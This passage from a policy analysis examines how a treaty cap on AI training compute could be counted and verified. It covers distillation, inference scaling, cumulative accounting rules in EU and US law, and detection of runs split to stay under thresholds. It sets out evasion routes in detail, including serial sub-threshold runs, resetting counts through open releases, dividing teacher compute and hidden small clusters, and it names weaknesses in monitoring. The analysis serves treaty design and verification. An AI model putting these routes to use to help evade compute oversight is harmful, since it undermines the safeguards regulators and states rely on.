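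Loss also does not measure the effects of what developers do after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Capability rose a great deal over much of that period, from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection for Anthropic, while publishing the company's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

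The measurement itself is open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it concedes that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. But broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

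OpenAI's pre-training clearly got much better in 2026. Nobody outside the company can work out from these figures how much of that improvement a developer could have achieved without increasing training compute (C).

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Better training recipes are one way to get more capability from a training run with capped compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) give figures for four others: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute at inference. Their paper is about thresholds for reporting in American and European law, and they warn that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure compute savings.

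Their figure for fine-tuning is 15% of the original training compute. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that produces a detectable change in general ability. Loss varies by about 1% from run to run, so a real improvement has to be about 2%. With the exponent of 0.15, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up. This says when fine-tuning starts to amount to further pre-training. It doesn't say how much fine-tuning can achieve. They also show three families of models (Bloomz, Flan and Minerva) whose test scores improved after fine-tuning that cost less than a tenth of the original training, and they cite a technique that brought large gains on particular tasks for 0.1 to 1%.

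Reasoning models have undermined Pistillo and Villalobos's assumption that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% as much compute as pre-training and rarely adds general ability. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length, and for DeepSeek-R1 this training took about 20% of the compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about equal pre-training losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and the reasoning model o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's capability index, as they appear to be, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress at the current frontier rate of 14 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

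All this fits under a plain cap of 10^24 FLOP. A state could spend 8 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training and 20% as much, 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

It is less clear whether such gains will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so provide a training signal. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, about a year apart, and that large-scale reinforcement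 learning may explain both cases. If so, a state that had not yet adopted it could gain a lot from doing so under a cap, while a state that had would already have most of that gain.

### Learning from an older model, or building on it

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related kinds of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. The evidence is mixed. Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a Llama 2 model. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher and DistilBERT 40% smaller, but these figures measure model size rather than training compute. In the one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot at equal performance, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute,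 a factor of 2.5.

They also cite two experiments in which reinforcement-learning agents learned from earlier agents. In one, the new agent caught up with an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and then overtook it. In the other, the new agent needed 10 to 15 times less training to match the old agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. A state whose best model is already at the limit wants to surpass that model, so the lower range is the better guide.

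The larger savings require a teacher model that is already stronger than anything the state may train. No state could lawfully train one after the treaty began, but dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025. A new run could learn from these models without repeating the compute used to train them. The treaty's counting rules would determine whether the teacher's training compute should count toward the student's total.

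Model expansion works in the opposite direction. The developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and trains the larger model from there, which is faster than starting from nothing. The savings Pistillo and Villalobos collected range from 20% to 76%, with the highest from an image model called DeiT-B. For language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, savings were mostly between 22% and 60%. With a 60% saving, a run of 10^24 FLOP would do the work of 2.5 × 10^24. That gain is useful, but at g = 3 ordinary research delivers as much in ten months.

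Multiplying all these factors together would overstate the gain. Distillation and expansion partly overlap, since both exploit work already done on an earlier model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that even separate improvements to a recipe gave a combined gain much smaller than the product of their individual gains. But Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of 6 a year, so savings from distillation could come on top of it. Those savings would come once for each stronger teacher, whereas g compounds every year.

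### Ord's argument about inference

The last route is to leave training unchanged and use more compute each time someone runs the model (inference compute). The model can write a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best, or reason for much longer before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The experiments they plot date from 2022 and 2024 and used repeated sampling, in which a model produces many answers and something picks out a correct one. In a mathematics test, ten times the samples improved results as much as five times the training compute.

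Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference scaling could break the strategy of governing AI through training thresholds. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which he rounds to 10^27. That increase, a factor of about 1,000, is as large as the gap between the lowest and highest caps in the proposals for bans. A drafter could add inference to the threshold, but Ord thinks the rule would then identify dangerous uses of models rather than dangerous models. The same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone ran it.

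Ord expected leading companies to shift their spending to inference because they seemed at the time to have reached the limits of pre-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's loss figures as proof that the limit was not real. But if a treaty forbids larger training runs, developers have the same reason to turn to inference, whether or not more pre-training would have improved their models.

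The most practical reply is that a company pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Scaling up inference 10,000-fold raises this to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take an H100 running at 40% of its full speed about 84 minutes. Half a million such answers would use about 10^24 FLOP, as much as the whole training run. Ord accepts this point but adds that a hundredfold increase in inference would make a dangerous model spread more slowly, because the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

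Using such a model widely therefore takes a lot of hardware. A million of these answers a day would occupy nearly 60,000 H100s, several times the size at which existing methods can usually find an unconcealed facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists signals that could reveal such sites, including electricity use, heat visible in infrared images and the billing records of cloud companies. But AI can't be distinguished from climate modelling or other heavy computing by power use alone, and Ord notes that inference, unlike training, is easy to spread over many locations.

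Some uses don't require wide deployment. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could produce around 270 of these answers a day. That wouldn't change an economy, but it might be enough to search for flaws in a rival's software or to work on a few hard research problems. Ord expects the first trouble to come from large increases on a small number of important tasks.

Gains also vary widely by task. Ord thinks that extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, or where people need a long time to find it. Many techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute adds nothing, though he observed that companies were raising the plateau quickly. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that ever higher spending per answer is probably not the main reason recent models have improved. So 10^27 is too high for most purposes.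 But programming and mathematics are among the tasks that gain most, and a state would want those skills for improving its next model.

Ord's other scenario is harder to answer. A developer can run a model with a great deal of inference, then train it to give the improved answers straight away. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching many moves ahead, and the developers trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. The extra inference doesn't have to be repeated with every use, because the gain is stored in the model's parameters. The final training step would count towards a cap, but the inference that produced the training data might not, depending on the counting rules.

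### Would a cap slow the research too?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A state under a cap couldn't exploit a method that helps only in runs larger than the cap allows, and might never discover it, since such a method can look useless in a small test. If the next major improvement resembles the transformer, it may offer only a modest advantage at 10^24 FLOP.

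That argument is weaker for other kinds of research. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which one carefully filtered dataset gave a claimed tenfold gain in efficiency, although most web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The runs in that study used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow research at that scale without approval, unless its separate restrictions on research applied. A cap on each run also doesn't limit how many small experiments a state can run. It may even free chips for them, because a laboratory that can't train a giant model has little other use for its largest clusters.

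Developers could also change what they work on. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pre-training loss would lead developers to push harder on reinforcement learning and spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The same concern applies to a cap on FLOP. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The models that would do this work already exist, or will before any treaty could take effect, and a cap on training would not stop anyone from using them.

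A cap would therefore probably lower g, mainly by making new architectures harder to find and less rewarding, but it seems unlikely to bring g down to 1. Even if g were 2.1, the lowest of the central estimates, a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a 10^25 FLOP run after about three years.

A rival could learn little about a developer's intent from capability gains made without more training compute. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, so any developer that pays for its own chips wants to train the same model with fewer FLOP, with or without a limit on compute.

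## What should count towards the limit?

Several ways of saving compute rely on earlier computation, such as training the teacher model from which a smaller model learns. Whether a cap restrains these methods depends on how much of that earlier computation the treaty counts towards the model's total. Cumulative accounting adds up all the compute used to produce a model, or used by a developer or state, instead of judging each training run alone. For a single model, the hard part is deciding which earlier computation to include.

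*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, reports that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. This mattered little when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and teaching models to reason, and regulators often don't count it.

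### One model, two totals

In this invented example, a laboratory works under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It trains a teacher model, has the teacher write a large set of problems and solutions, and keeps the best tenth. It tests several designs for a smaller student model and discards the trial versions. Then it pre-trains the student, post-trains it, and post-trains it again a year later.

| Work | FLOP | Narrow count | Broad count |
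|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 8 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Discarded trial runs | 2 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| First round of post-training | 8 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| Second round of post-training | 9 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **7.7 × 10^23** | **1.92 × 10^24** |

The same student is 23% under the cap or 92% over it, depending on which compute counts. The laboratory has hidden nothing. The teacher's run was 20% below 10^24 FLOP, and none of the others came near that figure. If the treaty applied the cap to each run separately, the two rounds of post-training would not even be added to the pre-training.

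### What existing laws count

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. According to a recital, this covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail on what counts. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

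Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that directly updates the model's parameters. They should also count compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. They may leave out compute used for training a teacher model, failed experiments, safety tests, and training reward models (separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning). Under these rules, the student model in the example counts as 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the cap.

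It is odd to count the compute a teacher model uses to generate data but not the compute used to train the teacher, since that training is what makes the data useful. A laboratory close to the limit would benefit from using more compute to train the teacher, which adds nothing to the total, and then generating fewer samples. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a model reported at 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP could have taken 1.2 × 10^24. That margin may be acceptable for deciding who must notify a regulator, but a rival would not want a ban to depend on it.

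Later work by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so the second round of post-training goes into the total even if the model is already on sale. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

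Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company B adds 2.9 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over the EU's threshold. But B added less than a third of the original compute and A did none of the extra training, so under the rule of thumb neither has to notify anyone. (The Commission could still designate the model on other grounds.) If each modified model counts as the original for the next company, eight companies in a row could multiply the compute almost tenfold by each adding just under a third, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 10. This gap is tolerable in a law meant to spare small firms. Under a treaty, however, a state could direct eight nominally separate firms to do this, so the limit would have to apply to the total compute that all of a state's companies use on the same model.

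Other drafters have set this minimum at different levels. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the United States to count fine-tuning once it passed 15% of the original compute. Under any such minimum, a developer could fine-tune in a series of steps that each stay just below it, unless the rule counts their combined compute.

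California's current law, SB 53, has no numerical minimum. Its threshold of 10^26 covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as cumulative compute. The law's definition does not mention teacher models or synthetic data, so applying it to the example gives the narrow total of 7.7 × 10^23.

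New York's legislators took a different approach to distillation. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This clause doesn't add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but depends on whether the teacher was itself over the threshold. The teacher in the example was not over the threshold, so a similar treaty clause would miss that case. It would, however, catch a state that trained a small model on the output of one of the many existing models above 10^24 FLOP.

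The National Law Review described New York's RAISE Act as covering distilled models, but that was before the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the final wording may differ. These definitions could also spread. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft bill from June 2026 closely follows the frontier-model rules of California, New York and Illinois.

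### Count everything, or only what went into the final model?

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for regulators. The first is to count everything a project spends. Two others let developers exclude open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. The rest deal mainly with how to count and report. For instance, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit itemised accounts.

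They disagree mainly with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, which had published the only other openly available guidance that they knew of. Its *Issue Brief* also permits approximations, as long as they change the total by less than 5%. But it would leave out discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that no information from them explicitly enters the finished one. If several variants of the same base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months. If a product draws on several models that were trained separately and never together, the developer would count each model's compute separately.

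The Forum's argument for leaving out discarded versions is weak as it stands, because laboratories use trials to choose which version to keep, and that choice improves the finished model. Under a cap, the Forum's rule would let a state train twenty versions at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and keep the best. Still, picking the best of twenty probably improves a model much less than a single run twenty times the size would, so counting every discarded FLOP in full would overstate what the trials contributed. The Forum's treatment of combined products should worry treaty drafters, because a state could train a separate specialist model for each important task, every one of them under the cap.

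Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of how much a narrow count can omit. When the company released its V3 model in December 2024, it put the cost of the official training at about $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose output the company had used to help train V3. The figure was accurate for what it covered, but a regulator could not have learned from it what V3 took to develop.

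*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers a more principled test. It counts every digital computation that could have changed a given output of the model if the computation's own result had been different. Aguirre calls these computations the compute causal graph. They include the model's training and the preparation of its data. If another model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. A teacher model's training therefore counts in full, but trials that people chose to discard do not.

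| Counting rule | Left out of the example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Teacher, synthetic data, discarded runs | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| European Commission | Teacher's training, discarded runs | 9.2 × 10^23 |
| Aguirre | Discarded runs | 1.72 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | Nothing, if it was all one project | 1.92 × 10^24 |

Taken literally, Aguirre's test would also count the training compute of an AI model that writes a laboratory's training code, unless someone significantly rewrites the code. A coding assistant trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then put every model built with its help over a cap of 10^24 FLOP before training began. Aguirre's own cap is 10^27 FLOP, which the assistant's training compute alone would not exceed. Ordinary web text raises the same problem, since AI models wrote some of it. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers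 may be unable to tell it from other public data.

The human cut-off is also easy to abuse. If software picks the best of twenty trials, all twenty should count because each could have affected the result. But a developer could avoid counting nineteen of them by having an employee look at the same scores and pick the highest.

### Borrowed models, safety work and shared research

Suppose a laboratory downloads an open model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and builds on it. Casper and colleagues would exclude the original training as a pre-existing open resource. The Commission would include it in the new model's total, because the new model incorporates the old parameters. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to decide which companies should carry a regulatory burden, because downloading a model does not make a small firm large. But a cap is meant to limit what the finished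 model can do, which does not depend on who did the original training.

An exemption for open models also gives a developer an incentive to reset its own compute count. It could train a model halfway, publish the parameters, and then continue training from the "open" model with its count back at zero. Casper and colleagues attach a six-month exception to their exemption, which would stop a developer in a hurry, but a state that plans years ahead could simply wait. It would be safer to count the compute behind a state's own releases permanently. Under a treaty, publishing at least has a drawback for the state, because its rival gets the half-finished model too.

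Counting safety work towards the limit would discourage it, because a state near the cap would have to give up some capability training for every FLOP it used to make the model safer. Safety tests are easy to exclude because they don't change the model, and the Commission leaves them out. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body authorise runs above the cap for safety evaluations and other approved purposes. Safety training is harder to separate from capability training, because fine-tuning a model to follow human preferences often makes it more useful as well. Casper and colleagues exempt only work that serves no purpose other than safety, so an inspector would have to judge why a developer did it. Inspectors could more easily check whether the work updated the model's parameters, and count it if it did. To reduce the disincentive, drafters could add a small fixed allowance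 for safety training, say 5% of the cap, though states would presumably use all of it, whatever the training was for.

Some research benefits many models. If one teacher serves twenty students, counting its 8 × 10^23 FLOP towards each of them adds up to 1.6 × 10^25, twenty times the compute actually used. Counting the teacher in full each time would be wrong for a budget on a state's total computing, but right for a cap on each model, because every student learned from the whole teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students is easy to exploit, though it looks fairer. In the example, the laboratory could train nineteen tiny throwaway students alongside the real one. Each of the twenty would then carry 4 × 10^22 FLOP of the teacher's compute, and the real student's total under Aguirre's rule would fall from 1.72 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^23.

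The Commission avoids the question for general research by excluding work that helps a model only through lessons humans learned. This exclusion suits a laboratory where people read the results and decide what to try next. If AI agents run the experiments and rewrite the training method themselves, the exclusion no longer clearly applies, and it isn't obvious what should replace it.

### The separate cap for post-training

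Scher and colleagues' draft treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models already exceed that cap, so the draft needs a rule for developers who build on someone else's model. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty counted that compute towards the total for any later training, even an hour of fine-tuning V3 would be illegal, and nobody could enforce the ban because the model's parameters are openly available. The draft therefore sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

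As worded, this cap applies to each run, and Scher and colleagues include no rule for adding up successive runs on one model, either in the definitions or in the article on training. Their notes suggest they wanted one, since they describe the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI" and explain the post-training cap as a way to prevent large modifications to old models. In a dispute over successive runs, the state training the model would cite the article, and its rival would cite the notes.

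What counts towards the limit matters because a developer could split a large run into several smaller ones. The post-training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the cap of 10^23. Six or seven runs just under the cap could do the same work. Inspectors could still refuse to approve one of these runs, but not on the grounds that it exceeded the cap.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. On an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, eleven weekly runs of about that size, each continuing to train the same model, would total more than 10^23 FLOP, and a year of them would total about 5 × 10^23. The model would have to be smaller than V3, whose 671 billion parameters would not fit in the cluster's memory at 16 bits, but many useful models are. The draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but resuming training from a saved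 copy is routine and needs no research.

Drafters could fix this by counting all training done on a model and anything derived from it since the treaty took effect, whoever did the work. Each old model would then have a lifetime allowance of 10^23 FLOP. Drafters would also need something like the Commission's rule on merged models, which adds up the compute used to train all the parameters that went into the merger. Otherwise a state could train ten copies separately and average them. The draft's technical body could propose such changes after the treaty took effect, but the United States and China would each have a veto, and by then one of them might be relying on the gap.

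### What a foreign inspector would have to see

The more of a model's history a treaty counts, the harder the total is to check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying even a single declared run. To confirm the broad total in the example, inspectors would also need records of every abandoned trial and of the teacher's training, which may have taken place years earlier at another site. A state could cut its declared total by 8 × 10^23 FLOP by leaving out the teacher, and checking the chips that trained the student would not reveal the omission.

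The records would also reveal secrets. Scher and colleagues already require developers to show inspectors all training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, under supervision and without letting them take data away. A full account would add which teacher model the laboratory used, how much it spent on synthetic data, and which experiments failed, which would help readers avoid repeating the failures. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their approach creates paperwork and security burdens, but they were considering regulators and companies, whereas under a treaty the accounts would go to inspectors from the rival state.

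A workable treaty would therefore probably count less than Casper and colleagues or Aguirre want. The history of a model's parameters is the easiest thing to check. A training run starts from either random numbers or an existing file, and inspectors can ask for that file and the records of the run that produced it. The compute used for pre-training, every later round of training, and generating synthetic data on monitored chips should count towards one total. Counting discarded trials is hardly worth the secrets that developers would have to reveal.

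Whether to count the teacher's training is the difficult choice, because in the example leaving it out is enough to bring the student under the cap. A clause like New York's original one would at least stop states from using the largest existing models as teachers, without requiring a full account of the teacher's training. Inspectors would still depend on the state to admit that it had used a teacher.

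## Can many small runs be recognised as one?

A rule that adds up all the training behind a model works only if inspectors can tell which runs belong to that model. Bank regulators have a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report may deposit $9,900 at a time.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. This rule doesn't combine deposits made on different days, but FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, says that they still count as structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report. Structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid the report, is a crime under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement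 prohibited*, with a sentence of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, gives its examiners a definition of structuring that covers any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days.

Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that transactions close to the $10,000 limit do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank needs to file only if it also has some reason to suspect unlawful activity.

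A treaty could copy both rules, but the one about purpose would be hard to enforce, because a government can't seize the messages of engineers in a rival state the way a prosecutor can seize a suspect's. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does have rules about purpose for hardware. Besides the ban on breaking up clusters, it bans rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. For training runs, though, a treaty would have to rely mainly on adding up the compute used in separate runs, over a period much longer than a day.

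A rule for combining small runs would also have to apply across companies. FinCEN has advised banks on when to count cash from separate businesses with a common owner together. In one case, a person with three companies regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. For AI developers in the same state, the equivalent signs would be shared chips, staff or model files.

### Adding up jobs in the cloud

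In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way for cloud companies to add up the compute used across separate runs. They consider three kinds of structuring: running the pieces of a job one after another, running them side by side, and disguising training as something else.

Their method relies on records that cloud companies mostly keep already, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Companies record which hardware each customer rents and for how long so that they can bill for it. They track power use and network traffic for maintenance, and some also track how busy each chip is. They don't normally look at the customer's code or data.

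The provider first sorts jobs into three classes, using set levels for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three levels counts as training, one that reaches only some as potentially training, and one that reaches none as something else. If the customer says that a job is training, the provider accepts that. The level for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, because each piece of a divided run is smaller than the whole. For a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. The same ratio under a cap of 10^24 would give 10^22, the level at which monitoring begins in the draft treaty.

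Next, the provider adds up the compute used by all of a customer's suspect jobs over every possible stretch of time. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. The customer goes on a list for inspection if the total passes the legal limit, or if the combined rate is high enough to train a frontier model within about three years. The second test can flag a divided run long before it is complete.

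If a state splits a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP into four equal legs, their combined compute passes the cap of 10^24 FLOP during the second leg. But a laboratory that trained four unrelated models, each as large as one leg, would reach the same total. The total therefore shows only that the jobs could have been one run, and an inspector would still have to check whether each leg after the first started from the file that the previous leg produced.

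Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can't defeat this kind of detection by disguising a job, because the customer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computing that the training needs. They concede that detection would fail if the separate jobs exchanged almost no data, since the provider would then have no link to find. If such training became practical at large scale, they think regulators might need chips that can prove what they have computed.

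Seferis and Fist argue for this design but did not test it on real workloads or against anyone trying to evade it. The closest evidence comes from studies reviewed by Heim and colleagues, in which software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs and ten of them belonged to a hidden run, that rate would wrongly flag about 500 jobs. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect very few companies to be training at the frontier.

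### When the state controls the provider

That expectation is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies could host one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 600 H100s for the same period. Many more companies could supply those, so inspectors would have to combine more records and check more customers.

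Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants its model within 18 months. They treat a delay of three years or more as effectively safe because the frontier will have moved on by then. Under a treaty that stops the frontier from advancing, a model that took three years to train might still be up to date. A state willing to wait could spread the training thinly enough to stay below the threshold for operations per second. Adding up the operations over time would still reveal the run, as long as the records went back far enough.

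The remaining assumptions are that providers know who their customers are and that they share reports with each other or with a central body. Customers can fake much of the identifying information, though Heim and colleagues think thorough checks are feasible for the few who rent computing on a very large scale. Shared reporting is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist think the obstacles are mainly political.

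Between rival states, these two assumptions are the weakest part of the scheme. The banking rules work because banks have more reason to fear the government than to help their customers. Heim and colleagues already worry about AI companies that own their data centres, where the provider is also the customer and has every reason to file a false report. A state that wants to exceed a cap could give every provider on its territory the same incentive by ordering it to leave out a job or invent a customer. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence work, and American orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Neither government would have much reason to trust reports from the other's cloud companies.

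So the method suits a government that is policing its own companies. To check a rival, inspectors would need evidence that the rival can't easily rewrite. Heim and colleagues describe the simplest kind, a "compute budget", which is the rated speed of the chips multiplied by the time they were available. No run at the site can be larger than that. But 5,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, about 13 times the cap, and their compute budget would be the same if they were only serving ordinary users. To help distinguish the two uses, the draft treaty would let inspectors install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether they produce the declared results.

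### Registering clusters and tracking chips

All of that applies only to sites that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues set the size limit for undeclared clusters, 16 H100s, to fit their limits on training. Sixteen H100s have a combined rated speed of 16 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so a run at the cap would take

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days.

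Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the rated speed. They call those assumptions realistic but optimistic. The limit turns a cap on total FLOP into a cap on speed, which inspectors can check by counting chips. This works for only one cluster at a time, so the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, a fast connection or a common workload.

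MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) finds that training spread over many small, unregistered sites is feasible at extra cost. The draft already forbade this, but MIRI points out that someone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI therefore added a memory test to the definition, so a cluster now needs registration if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Chips have to hold the model in memory while they train it, and a limit on speed alone misses slow chips with plenty of memory. According to MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. These results extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

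The larger number of sites probably matters more than the extra cost, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2025 to be well within a state's budget. Every site needs equipment and visits from technicians, any of whom might talk. Suppose each site independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the whole network. With 1,000 sites, the secret survives 37% of the time, and with 5,000 it survives less than 1% of the time. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the chance would be much lower for a state that could frighten its technicians into silence or keep them from learning what the sites were for. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. That is plausible, but it is the judgement of the institute that wrote the treaty, and it depends heavily on whether whistleblowers could reach anyone safely.

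The draft's other defence is to leave few chips unaccounted for. Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where available. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a state couldn't pass off working chips as scrap. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Concentrated production makes this easier, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States and China could also demand a challenge inspection of any suspicious site, and a search of one small site might reveal links to the others.

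Koopmanschap and Barten support this emphasis on chips. They find that controls on the supply chain and on individual chips remain fairly effective when a treaty must find smaller clusters, but the search for hidden facilities does not. They think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively conceals its facilities. A site with 10,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day at full rated speed. A state with such a site wouldn't need to divide its runs, so detecting divided runs is useful only if the treaty also keeps chips out of large secret sites.

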